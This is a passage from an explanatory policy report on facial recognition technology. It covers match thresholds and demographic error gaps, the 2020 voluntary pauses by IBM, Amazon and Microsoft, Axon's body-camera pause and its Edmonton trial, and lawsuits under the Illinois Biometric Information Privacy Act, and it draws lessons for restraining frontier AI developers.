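# Facial recognition pauses, bans and privacy lawsuits: lessons for restraining frontier AI developers

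## How facial recognition works, who supplies it, and what counts as restraint

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces, either to confirm who someone is or to find out who an unknown person is. People use it to unlock phones, border officers use it to check passports, and police use it to identify people in photographs. The United States has no general federal law on facial recognition. Between 2008 and 2026, much of the pressure on the technology came instead from companies that paused sales to police in 2020, individuals who sued under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, and cities that barred their own agencies from using it.

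*Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (Leslie, 2020), an explainer for the Alan Turing Institute in London, took the pauses, lawsuits and bans over facial recognition as evidence that the technology's spread "is not inevitable at all". *Global Frameworks for Regulating Facial Recognition Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Öge and Quintin, 2025) draws lessons from facial recognition for governing AI in general. It is harder to say whether any such lessons apply to frontier AI developers. These are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and analyze across many subjects.

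### From a photograph to a match

A digital photograph is stored as a grid of numbers recording brightness and color. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) divides facial recognition into three steps. The software first checks whether the photograph contains a face. It then converts the face into a string of numbers called a face template. Finally, it compares that template with one or more stored templates and gives each pair a similarity score.

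Fifty years ago, the first automatic systems compared faces using landmarks such as the corner of the mouth. Engineers now train a neural network to find its own features. *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, 2024) describes one common method. Engineers give the network three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and adjust it until the two photographs of the same person produce similar templates and the third produces a different one. The trained network can make usable templates for people who were not in the training photographs, so a vendor (a company that makes or sells such a system) can sell much the same software to a bank and to a police force.

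A bank and a police force will probably use facial recognition for different tasks. Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares a new image with a single stored face, for example to check that someone is the person in the passport. Identification, or one-to-many search, compares a new image with a gallery of stored faces, which might hold mugshots, driver's license photos or pictures taken from the internet.

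In both cases the software produces only a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a match. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but more misses. The American Civil Liberties Union showed how much this choice matters when it ran members of Congress through Amazon's system, Rekognition, and got 28 false matches with other people's mugshots. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts the dispute that followed, in which both sides seem to have had a fair point. Amazon objected that the testers had left the threshold at its default of 80%, when its documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU replied that a system with an inaccurate default and little guidance was itself dangerous.

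Police often work without a threshold. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory that tests these algorithms, considers a fixed threshold appropriate for automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where staff rarely intervene. For investigations after a crime, NIST looks at how the software ranks faces. The software lists the most similar faces in order, and a person reviews them. Even with a perfect algorithm, a list of fifty different people includes at least forty-nine who are the wrong person.

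Those investigations use after-the-fact searches, in which someone submits a saved image and studies the results. In a live search, cameras scan a crowd and the software compares each passing face with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police has reported making 100 arrests using facial recognition with mounted cameras. A live search leaves little time to catch a false match because the person is already walking past.

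### How many innocent people one search returns

Suppose an analyst searches for a man who is not in the gallery, so that any match is false. Let the gallery hold 12.3 million people, the number in the main test set that Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) used in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*. Set the threshold so that photographs of two different people match one time in a million. By the Federation of American Scientists' account, the best system of March 2026 misses a true pair of mugshots only about one time in 500 at that setting, which is excellent for verification. A search, however, makes 12.3 million comparisons:

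12,300,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 12.3

So the search returns about twelve innocent people. At a looser false match rate of 0.003%, which NIST uses in another verification test, it returns about 370.

Searches can use much stricter thresholds for this reason. The Federation reports that, in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, the best system returned a false match in about one search in 300 and missed about one true match in 2,000. That is roughly one false match in 480 million comparisons. If that rate held for the larger gallery, about one search in forty would return an innocent person.

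These are favorable conditions. The system that had missed one match in 500 missed about one in 30 when it compared kiosk camera images with a gallery of visa photos, and results with surveillance stills can be far worse. The multiplication also assumes that every comparison carries the same risk, but testing shows that it doesn't. Live search also requires many comparisons. If ten thousand people walk past a camera linked to a watchlist of a thousand, the software makes ten million comparisons.

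### The dispute over bias

Much of the early argument was about which innocent people the software would wrongly list as candidates. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) found that commercial software guessed gender much less accurately for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men. Public debate often missed that this software did not identify anyone. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) tested recognition itself and found larger gaps between groups in false matches than in missed matches. These gaps appeared in many algorithms but not all.

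Accuracy has since improved a great deal. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the error rate in NIST's mugshot searches fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor reporting on its own product, says its errors in searches of visa and border photographs have dropped by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The gaps between demographic groups have not closed to the same extent. Among the ten best systems in the Federation's summary of NIST data, the false match rate averaged about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. For the top system as of March 2025, the rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

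These ratios call for some caution because small subgroups make them noisy, and cameras and labeling differ between countries. The chief scientist of one leading vendor told the Federation that the racial gap in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. A large ratio between two tiny error rates may matter little to someone unlocking a phone, but it matters more in a police search, where poor images raise all the error rates.

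Some of the harm comes from how police use the algorithms' matches. The Federation counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software suggested him as a match for a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face and police arrested him without corroborating evidence. A better algorithm might have spared him, but so might a rule limiting what police may do with a match.

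### Who supplies a search

A single search can involve four parties. The algorithm maker writes the software that produces and compares templates, and the database owner holds the gallery. A cloud host may rent out the computers that run the software. The deployer is the police force, shop, employer or platform that uses the system. One company can fill several of these roles. Clearview AI sells police a search tool and access to a gallery that it claims holds more than 70 billion images from the internet. Amazon developed and hosted Rekognition.

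The agency that uses a facial recognition app may not be the organization that developed it or the one whose systems it relies on. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people on the street. *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026), published by the campaign site Ban the Cams, names the Japanese company NEC as the developer. According to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*, the app relies on systems belonging to Customs and Border Protection. Bloomberg News reported in *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) that the government databases behind the app contain more than 1.2 billion face images.

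A refusal by Amazon to sell to police would not affect that app. A city ordinance binds the city's own police, so federal agents could keep scanning faces on the same streets. If NEC withdrew, another vendor's algorithm could use the same 1.2 billion images. A rule binding ICE would stop ICE, but perhaps not other agencies. Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that ICE meant to give potentially more than a thousand other agencies access to a face-scanning app for checking immigration status.

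Restrictions on funding also leave gaps. In April 2023 the federal housing department barred recipients of one safety grant from spending it on facial recognition. The Commission on Civil Rights pointed out that the bar covered only future recipients, so housing agencies that already owned such systems could keep using them.

Sometimes a deployer does not know which facial recognition systems its staff use. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that several of them track their employees' use of outside systems and assess the risks (GAO 2021). By March 2026 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had still not done the risk assessment.

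### The missing federal law

In September 2024 the Commission on Civil Rights found no federal law or regulation that expressly authorized or limited the federal government's use of facial recognition. General laws still applied, including the Privacy Act of 1974, which constrains how agencies handle personal information, and civil rights statutes, which forbid discrimination whatever the tool. Federal regulators also banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years, after its systems had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

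Half of the Commission's finding is now out of date, because express authority now exists at the border. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2025) describes a regulation, in force since December 26, 2025, that lets the department require all non-citizens to be photographed when they enter or leave the country. MIT's notice to its international community, *DHS Announces Final Rule to Implement Biometric Entry/Exit Program*, adds that the rule does not cover US citizens.

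The United States still had no single comprehensive statute on facial recognition in September 2026, when a congresswoman reintroduced a bill for a moratorium on federal use (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). A narrower bill, which four members of Congress introduced that February, would ban ICE and Customs and Border Protection from using the technology (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026).

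The federal limits that did exist were internal policies, which can be weak. Under a September 2023 Homeland Security directive, agents were not supposed to use facial recognition as the sole basis for civil enforcement. The text disappeared from the department's website soon after February 14, 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*. Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* reports that when the federal privacy board asked, the department could not confirm whether the directive was still policy.

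### What counts as restraint

The Commission on Civil Rights reports that by April 2023 three federal agencies, including the Secret Service and the Drug Enforcement Administration, had told GAO that they no longer used Clearview. This alone shows only that they had dropped one product, since they might have stopped running face searches altogether or bought them from another supplier. A restriction on facial recognition can have four outcomes, and each takes different evidence to establish.

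- A use has stopped when the deployer no longer carries it out and nobody else does so on the deployer's behalf. A canceled contract is not enough to show this, because an officer can ask a neighboring force to run the photograph. Search logs or an outside audit come closer.
- Displacement means that the use continues through another supplier, agency or place. To detect it, an investigator has to follow the use along the supply chain and look for new contracts and for requests to other forces.
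- A use is reshaped when it continues on different terms. A company might give notice and obtain consent before it makes a template, or a police force might demand independent evidence before an arrest. A new written policy is weak proof. The Justice Department adopted a policy in 2023 that treats matches only as leads, and the Commission found too little data to tell whether its staff obeyed.
- The use may also go on unchanged. Showing this takes records from before and after the restriction, since an absence of recorded searches may only mean that nobody kept count.

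One restriction can produce several of these at once, for instance by stopping one vendor's sales while a rival picks up the customers.

Each outcome also has to be compared with what would have happened anyway. Those three agencies dropped Clearview although no general federal law forced them to, so a ban passed that spring would have looked effective even if it had no effect. The Federation of American Scientists puts the share of US police departments that use facial recognition at ten percent. A ban on a randomly chosen department would therefore probably not stop any existing use, though it might prevent a later purchase. Large city forces may well be more likely to use the technology, so it is important to establish what a given force was doing before the vote. Error rates are also falling, so a drop in false matches after a new rule may be due to the vendor's improvements to its software.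 The most useful comparisons are with similar police forces that faced no ban over the same years, and with the same company's product in states where the law differed.

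## Voluntary pauses by facial recognition vendors

In one week of June 2020, amid protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each promised to stop supplying some form of facial recognition, though no law required them to. The three promises differed in ways that mattered a good deal later, although their timing made them look like a single decision by the technology industry to stop selling to police.

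### The parts of a pause

A voluntary pause is a company's own promise to stop selling, using or developing something, which no law requires. It has four parts:

- The scope is what the company will stop doing, and for which customers.
- The duration is how long it will stop.
- The exit condition is the event or date that ends the pause.
- The checker is whoever can find out whether the company is keeping its word.

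A company can leave any of these blank when it makes the promise, and fill in the blank later to suit itself.

Several other kinds of decision resemble pauses. In a product withdrawal, the company discontinues something for everybody, as Facebook did with its face-tagging system in 2021. A terms-of-service limit leaves the product on sale but restricts by contract what customers may do with it. A company may also refuse to enter a market, in which case it has no product to suspend. Google did this in December 2018, when its executive Kent Walker announced that Google Cloud would not offer a general-purpose facial recognition service, meaning one that any customer could use on any face, until it had worked through technology and policy questions. Google Photos still grouped users' own pictures by face, and in 2019 Google began offering approved media companies a tool that recognizes celebrities.

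The three promises of June 2020 differed in every part but the last:

| Company | Scope | Duration | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | "General purpose" facial recognition | Open-ended | None |
| Amazon | Police use of its facial recognition | One year | The end of the year |
| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments | Until the exit condition | A national law "grounded in human rights" |

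None of the three companies named an outside party to check that it kept its promise, and only Amazon plainly suspended existing business with police. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at the time that the company did not sell facial recognition to US police departments (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). Microsoft was therefore refusing to enter a market, while IBM's promise was closer to a product withdrawal.

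### IBM and "general purpose"

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter that the company would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition. He also said IBM would not condone the use of any technology, including other vendors' products, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights.

Three years later IBM signed a contract with Britain's Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration, to develop a national biometrics platform. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reports, citing contract documents, that IBM would start with fingerprint matching, then add face matching for immigration and finally for law enforcement. The Home Office first listed the contract at £65.6 million and then corrected the figure to £54.7 million, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes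 debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*.

IBM denied that the contract conflicted with the letter. Its spokesman said police and immigration staff would use the platform to identify suspects from stored photographs and fingerprints. The platform could not accept video, which a system would normally need to pick faces out of a crowd, so IBM did not consider it a tool of mass surveillance.

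This defense works better for the commitment about "general purpose" products than for the one about uses. A platform built to order for one ministry is arguably not "general purpose", if that means a product any customer can buy and use for any purpose. IBM used the phrase in its policy papers without specifically defining it, so nobody can show conclusively that the contract breaks that commitment. The commitment about uses is harder to square with the contract. The platform runs one-to-many searches, and in September 2020 IBM described one-to-many matching as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance" and other abuses. IBM was then urging the US government to restrict exports because it worried about how foreign governments might use the technology.

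Searching a database for one suspect is still different from scanning a crowd, and a technology that invites abuse can be used without it. Amnesty International's researcher Matt Mahmoudi told Wilding that no one-to-many use is compatible with human rights law, a stricter standard than IBM ever accepted. But someone who read Krishna's letter in 2020 would probably not have expected IBM to be building a face search for British police by 2023. IBM's promise had no end date or exit condition, so it never expired, but it turned out to permit more than it had seemed to.

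### Amazon and "police use"

In the two-paragraph statement *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon promised to stop "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" for a year. It did not specify any kinds of police work or countries. It exempted organizations that search for trafficking victims and missing children, and hoped the year might give Congress enough time to write rules.

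Congress did not pass a law in that year. In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause "until further notice" without giving a reason, as Courthouse News' *Amazon to Extend Ban on Police Use of Face Recognition Tech* reported. The extension removed the only fixed condition for ending the pause, so Amazon could now end it whenever it liked. As of May 2026, the moratorium was still in the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm.

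The scope in those terms is much narrower than in the announcement. AWS bars police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature in connection with criminal investigations, but lets them use it to look for missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* traced this wording through archived copies of the terms. The copy from June 24, 2020 did not mention the moratorium. The limit to criminal investigations appeared in copies from June 26 onward, sixteen days after the announcement. Amazon thus wrote the narrower version almost at once, in a long legal document that few readers of the announcement would have opened.

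In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition in its public inventory of AI systems. The FBI was customizing the software to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images. Amazon denied that it had relaxed its moratorium, which covered only face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations. It added that many Rekognition features do not analyze or compare faces.

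A customer can use Rekognition to look for a gun in a picture without comparing faces, so the inventory does not show that the FBI searched for anyone's face. It does not rule that out, and neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to facial recognition. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the pause applied to federal agencies and whether local police could use facial recognition through the FBI. Amazon answered by restating the pause. Pisani and O'Brien (2020), in *Amazon bans police use of face recognition technology for a year*, had raised the question about federal agencies the morning after the announcement and got no reply.

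Besides the clause about "police departments", the 2026 AWS terms set rules for any "law enforcement agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before anyone acts on an identification that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must tell the public how it uses the technology. Sustained surveillance of one person requires a warrant or some other independent review, except in emergencies. AWS defines a law enforcement agency as a government entity whose primary work is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. That definition fits the FBI at least as well as a city police force.

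If the pause covered every such agency, these rules would apply to almost nothing. Amazon may not count the FBI as a police department, and so would allow it to compare faces. Or the rules may be left over from before the pause, since AWS told shareholders in 2022 that it had reviewed its terms for law enforcement in early 2020. Outsiders can't tell from the contract alone which explanation is right.

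Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* describes a similar dispute in Britain, where former employee Charles Forrest alleges in a lawsuit that Amazon broke its promise by selling Rekognition to UK law enforcement. Amazon says it has kept the promise.

Enforcement also depends on Amazon. AWS told shareholders that it would suspend or terminate a customer's access to Rekognition if it determined that the customer was violating its terms, but it is unclear how often it would find out. In November 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* relayed a Guardian investigation, which reported that the Israeli military had uploaded the photos to use Rekognition. An AWS spokesperson said the company had no "visibility" into the workloads customers run in its cloud. The pause applies to police, so it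 would not cover this use even if every detail is correct. But if AWS cannot see what an army does with Rekognition, it presumably cannot see whether a police force is looking for a missing child or a burglary suspect. It may know from its billing records that a customer used face comparison, but not why.

### Microsoft and the national law

Microsoft's condition for ending its pause was the most demanding of the three. Smith said the company would not sell to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights", so the pause had no fixed end date and a state law would not be enough to end it.

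Microsoft still kept some discretion, because someone has to decide whether a law is sufficiently grounded in human rights. The condition also gave the company a reason to promote laws it could accept. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Vanian that Microsoft should stop backing state bills that would "legitimize and expand" police use of facial recognition. The ACLU had opposed one such bill in California.

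By September 2026 the condition had still not been met. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a moratorium bill, but even that bill might not release Microsoft from its promise, because a law about federal systems would not necessarily govern the local police departments Smith was talking about.

The scope of Microsoft's pause has held up fairly well. When Wilding asked the company about its position in 2023, a spokeswoman pointed to a policy that prohibits use of its Azure face service "by or for state or local police in the US". This is stronger in one respect than a promise not to sell, because it also bars contractors from running searches for the police. However, it does not cover federal agencies or police in other countries. The restriction to the United States was less surprising than the limits in Amazon's terms, because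 Microsoft had named the country from the start. By its own wording, the pause should still apply in 2026.

### What police lost

The promises could reduce police use of facial recognition only where police depended on these three companies, and few seem to have done so. Clare Garvie, a Georgetown University researcher who had gathered public records from police forces, told Pisani and O'Brien that she had found only two US agencies using or testing Rekognition. Police in Orlando, Florida, had tested it and decided against it. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon was using it, and announced after Amazon's decision that it was suspending facial recognition use indefinitely.

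Washington County is the clearest case of a pause stopping an existing use, since the office did not announce a switch to another supplier. There may have been other users, because records requests miss agencies that do not answer fully. FedScoop cites a 2019 report that the FBI had been testing Rekognition on surveillance footage since 2018, which would make it another user. Still, Garvie called Amazon's decision "an important symbolic step" by a company that was not a major player. Many agencies relied on lesser-known vendors, such as NEC, Idemia, Cognitec and Motorola Solutions, that were not bound by the June promises.

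Clearview AI is an obvious place to look for displacement. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in January 2020 that, by the company's count, more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using Clearview in the previous year. In August 2020 The Verge quoted its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, as saying that more than 2,400 police agencies used it. In March 2023 Ton-That told the BBC that Clearview had run nearly a million searches for US police.

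These numbers are only weak evidence that police moved from Amazon to Clearview. The figures came from Clearview, and an agency that "used" its software may only have taken a free trial. Much of the growth also came before the pauses. Ryan Mac and colleagues at BuzzFeed News reported in 2021, from leaked data, that people at 1,803 public bodies had used or tried Clearview by February 2020, four months before the pauses began.

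The products also differed. A police force using Rekognition had to supply its own gallery, such as its mugshots, while Clearview came with billions of faces. A detective trying to identify someone with no arrest record therefore had a reason to want Clearview whether or not Amazon was selling Rekognition. Still, the numbers show that police could keep buying face searches, and that a vendor that had not paused could grow quickly while better-known companies stayed out of the market.

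Amazon continued to do business with police in other ways. Biometric Update's *Amazon's quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* describes emails in which an AWS team promoted other companies' surveillance products to police departments. The products included license-plate tracking from Flock Safety and video search and face tracking from Veritone. This doesn't break the pause, which covers one feature of Amazon's own software. But police who can't use Rekognition to compare faces can still get Amazon's advice on which surveillance tools to buy, and may run them on Amazon's computers.

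### Axon's longer pause

Axon, which makes the Taser and is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States, had refused a year earlier to put facial recognition on its cameras. That refusal probably mattered more to police than any other vendor's. If Axon leaves the technology off its cameras, a great many officers go without it, whatever other software their department owns.

In 2019 Axon's AI ethics board, a group of outside advisers, concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed that face matching raised "serious ethical concerns", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). The company kept the feature off its cameras but continued its research in the laboratory. Unlike the three promises of 2020, this one followed advice from outsiders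 who had examined the question, but they could not enforce it. In 2022 the board's chair, Barry Friedman, and seven other members resigned over Axon's plans for a drone armed with a Taser.

The pause on body cameras ended at least partly in December 2025. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announced that up to 50 officers in the Canadian city would wear Axon cameras with facial recognition, the first such test by any police force. According to an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado, the software compared faces with a list of 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape, and another 724 with serious warrants. It did not alert the officers wearing the cameras, and staff reviewed possible matches later at the station. The test was to run in daylight until the end of the month.

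In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) wrote that Axon had stopped in 2019 because the technology "was not ready for responsible use". Readiness was in effect the condition for ending the pause, and Axon itself judged that the technology was now ready enough to test on the public. Smith told the Associated Press that it had become much more accurate, which fits the general improvement in federal tests. He called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch, and said that testing outside the United States would inform later evaluations, including American ones.

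Friedman objected, saying Axon should publish the evaluations behind its decision. Axon would not name the company that supplied the algorithm, so outsiders could not look up the algorithm's results in public tests. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* later reported that the supplier was Corsight. Axon conceded that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, which was one of the original reasons for caution.

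Edmonton police and Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, disagreed about whether the trial needed her approval. McLeod received the police's privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial. She said they had gone ahead without her approval, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need permission. The city's police commission had reviewed the project in September and raised no objection. Friedman thought a trial was a good idea in principle but said police and vendors should not make the decision alone.

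### Whether the promises cost anything

Defenders of these pauses can point first to how long they lasted. Amazon promised one year, and its pause was approaching six when AWS published its 2026 terms. Axon kept facial recognition off its cameras for six years while, by Smith's account, police agencies were asking for it. There is also some sign of a norm among body camera makers. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, told the Associated Press that it could add facial recognition to its cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively, though it did not rule out doing so later. It is not certain that Motorola held back because Axon did, but it apparently chose not to take business it was free to pursue.

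The cost in sales is harder to establish. Microsoft gave up no current sales to US police departments, because it had none, and Amazon seems to have had few. The pauses may still have cost future sales. AWS told its shareholders that in early 2020 it had spent "significant resources" on its terms for law enforcement and had consulted police customers about them, so it probably did not expect to leave that market. Daniel Castro, of the industry-backed Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, complained in 2020 that the lack of national rules would delay getting the technology to police. That suggests at least one supporter of the industry expected the lost supply to matter.

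Critics reply that a company gives up little when it pauses a small line of business under heavy pressure. The ACLU (2020) pointed out that it had campaigned against Amazon's sales to police for two years before Amazon announced its pause. Vanian (2020), in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, noted that the decision came during nationwide protests over racial injustice. The companies may also have had reasons they did not disclose. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which had ended with an organization abandoning the system. They suspected that shareholder pressure and financial forecasts had influenced some of these decisions without appearing in public sources. Their cases were not a representative sample, so the 24 successes do not mean that most campaigns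 work.

Brad Smith made the strongest argument against relying on pauses when he warned that if all the responsible companies left the police market, they would "cede this market to those who are not prepared to take a stance". He was arguing for a national law, and a company that wants to sell to police has an interest in making this argument. But his prediction was reasonable, because a pause removes very little supply if the company has few police customers, and a company with many has more to lose by pausing. Axon is a partial exception, perhaps because it could still sell its cameras without facial recognition.

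The companies made no arrangements for anyone to check their commitments, but a few outsiders managed to do so. Wilding worked from documents about a public contract. FedScoop found the FBI's project because an executive order had required federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems, and Computer Weekly used a public web archive to date Amazon's wording. In the IBM and FBI cases, the information came from the government customer, not the vendor. Caitlin Seeley George, of the campaign group Fight for the Future, told FedScoop that companies like Amazon can change their minds at any time and decide for themselves what their promises mean. Cagle suggested that if Amazon had supplied face recognition to the Justice Department after promising not to, it might have "engaged in deception". That could give a regulator grounds to act, but the regulator would first have to establish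 what Amazon had promised and what the FBI had used.

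## How the Illinois right to sue works

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) sets duties that companies cannot reword as they could the terms of a voluntary pause. It also lets people themselves sue a company that mishandles scans of their faces or fingerprints.

### Who can enforce a privacy law

A private right of action lets affected people, as well as the government, sue over a violation. In his 2020 essay *BIPA*, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog described the Illinois statute as the only biometric privacy law in the country with such a right. Texas and Washington also have biometric privacy laws, but only the state attorney general can sue under them. A customer in Texas whose face a shop scans illegally can complain to that office, which may not have time to bring a case.

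Regulators can also issue orders against individual companies. The five-year ban on facial recognition in Rite Aid's stores applied only to Rite Aid, and it depended on federal officials deciding to pursue the case.

A person can bring an ordinary negligence claim without a special statute or a government lawyer, but has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused a kind of harm that courts compensate. Privacy cases often fail because the person suing can't prove this. As Hartzog explains, courts have long been skeptical of emotional or reputational harm without a physical or financial loss. Thieves may also hold stolen data for years before using it, so victims often don't know who wronged them. Under BIPA, proving the violation is enough, and the statute sets a minimum sum for it.

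### What BIPA requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face. A photograph does not count, but a scan of the face's geometry does, which is why people have been able to sue over face templates that companies made from ordinary photos. Companies have five duties:

- **Retention:** A company that holds biometric data must publish a policy for destroying it, and follow that policy. The deadline is when the original purpose is satisfied or three years after the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.
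- **Consent:** Before collecting the data, the company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. It must also get a written release, which can be an electronic signature.
- **Profit:** The company may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data. This rule has no exception for people who consent.
- **Disclosure:** The company may not pass the data on without consent, unless this completes a financial transaction the person asked for, or a law, warrant or subpoena requires it.
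- **Security:** The company must protect the data with the care that is reasonable in its industry, and at least as well as it protects other confidential information.

The rule on profit is the only outright ban. A company that completes the required paperwork can scan any number of faces, and an employer can make signing the release a condition of the job.

Someone who wins a case can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are larger. They don't have to prove a financial loss to receive these fixed sums, which are called statutory damages. The court can also order the company to pay the winner's legal fees and change its conduct.

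### Who is exempt

BIPA applies only to private entities. It exempts state and local agencies, the Illinois courts, and contractors while they are working for a state agency or local government. The Chicago police can therefore run a face search without anyone's consent, and a company running the software for them does not need consent for that work either. A company working for a federal agency is not covered by the contractor exemption and would need some other defense. The exemptions leave a serious gap if the aim is to restrain facial recognition, since police use was the main concern behind the pauses of 2020.

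The Act also exempts banks and other financial institutions that a federal privacy law already covers, as well as information that health care providers capture from patients.

Courts have made BIPA's reach depend partly on how a company designs its product. In *Barnett v. Apple*, which the Legislative Reference Bureau's *2023 Case Report* (2023) summarizes for Illinois lawmakers, customers sued over the face and fingerprint recognition on Apple's devices. A trial court dismissed the case, and the appellate court upheld the dismissal. It held that Apple neither possessed nor collected the data because Apple did not control it. The data stayed on each customer's own device, where the customer could delete it. A company can avoid much of BIPA by never receiving the scans, which arguably protects customers better than a consent form would.

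### From one thumbprint to 1,600 lawsuits

Illinois passed BIPA after a well-known fingerprint-scanning business went bankrupt. According to Hartzog, the Illinois House approved it unanimously and without discussion. Few people sued under the law before the mid-2010s, probably in part because fewer companies were scanning faces and fingerprints. Lawyers also could not be sure whether a client needed to show harm, how long the client had to sue, or how many violations a court would count. The Illinois Supreme Court settled these questions between 2019 and 2023, each time in favor of the people suing.

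A case against an amusement park raised the question of whether people must show harm before they can sue. In 2014 Alexander Rosenbach, who was 14, visited Six Flags Great America on a school trip and scanned his thumb to get a season pass. According to the complaint, nobody told him or his mother in writing why the park wanted the print or how long it would keep it, and neither signed a release. His mother sued on his behalf but did not allege that anyone had misused the print. An appellate court held that a merely "technical" violation did not entitle him to sue.

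In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court reversed that ruling. BIPA lets anyone "aggrieved" by a violation sue, and Illinois courts had understood that word since 1913 to include a person whose legal rights someone had invaded. The judges pointed out that the legislature had been clear when it wanted to require actual damage, as in the state's consumer fraud law. They also thought that making people wait for a loss would defeat the Act's purpose, because nobody can replace a compromised fingerprint. The court decided only that Alexander could sue without further injury, not whether Six Flags had broken the law.

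Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, wrote that the decision had "likely unleashed another wave" of class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. By June 2019, five months after the decision, people had filed more than 300 class actions under BIPA, by a count that Hartzog cites. Some of these, including one against Facebook, were filed before *Rosenbach*, so the decision sped up an existing trend.

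Anyone who sues in federal court must also have a concrete injury, because the US Constitution requires one even when state law does not. In *Patel v. Facebook*, also in 2019, a federal appeals court accepted that creating a face template without consent is such an injury. The judges noted that Facebook could use a template to find the same person in any of the hundreds of millions of photos that users uploaded each day.

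BIPA doesn't set a time limit for lawsuits, so courts had to apply one from other Illinois law. Jorome Tims sued his former employer, a trucking company, over a fingerprint time clock. The company argued for the one-year limit that applies to claims about publishing private matters. An appellate court applied a one-year limit to claims about sale or disclosure and a five-year limit to the rest. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court applied the five-year limit to every BIPA claim, mainly because two limits for one statute would confuse people whose claims rested on the same facts.

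Two weeks later the court ruled on how to count violations. The restaurant chain White Castle had required Latrina Cothron, a manager, to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use a company computer, and it sent each scan to another firm to verify. White Castle argued that she had sued too late because her claim arose in 2008, with the first scan after BIPA took effect. If so, even a five-year limit would have run out in 2013. Cothron replied that every scan gave her a new claim.

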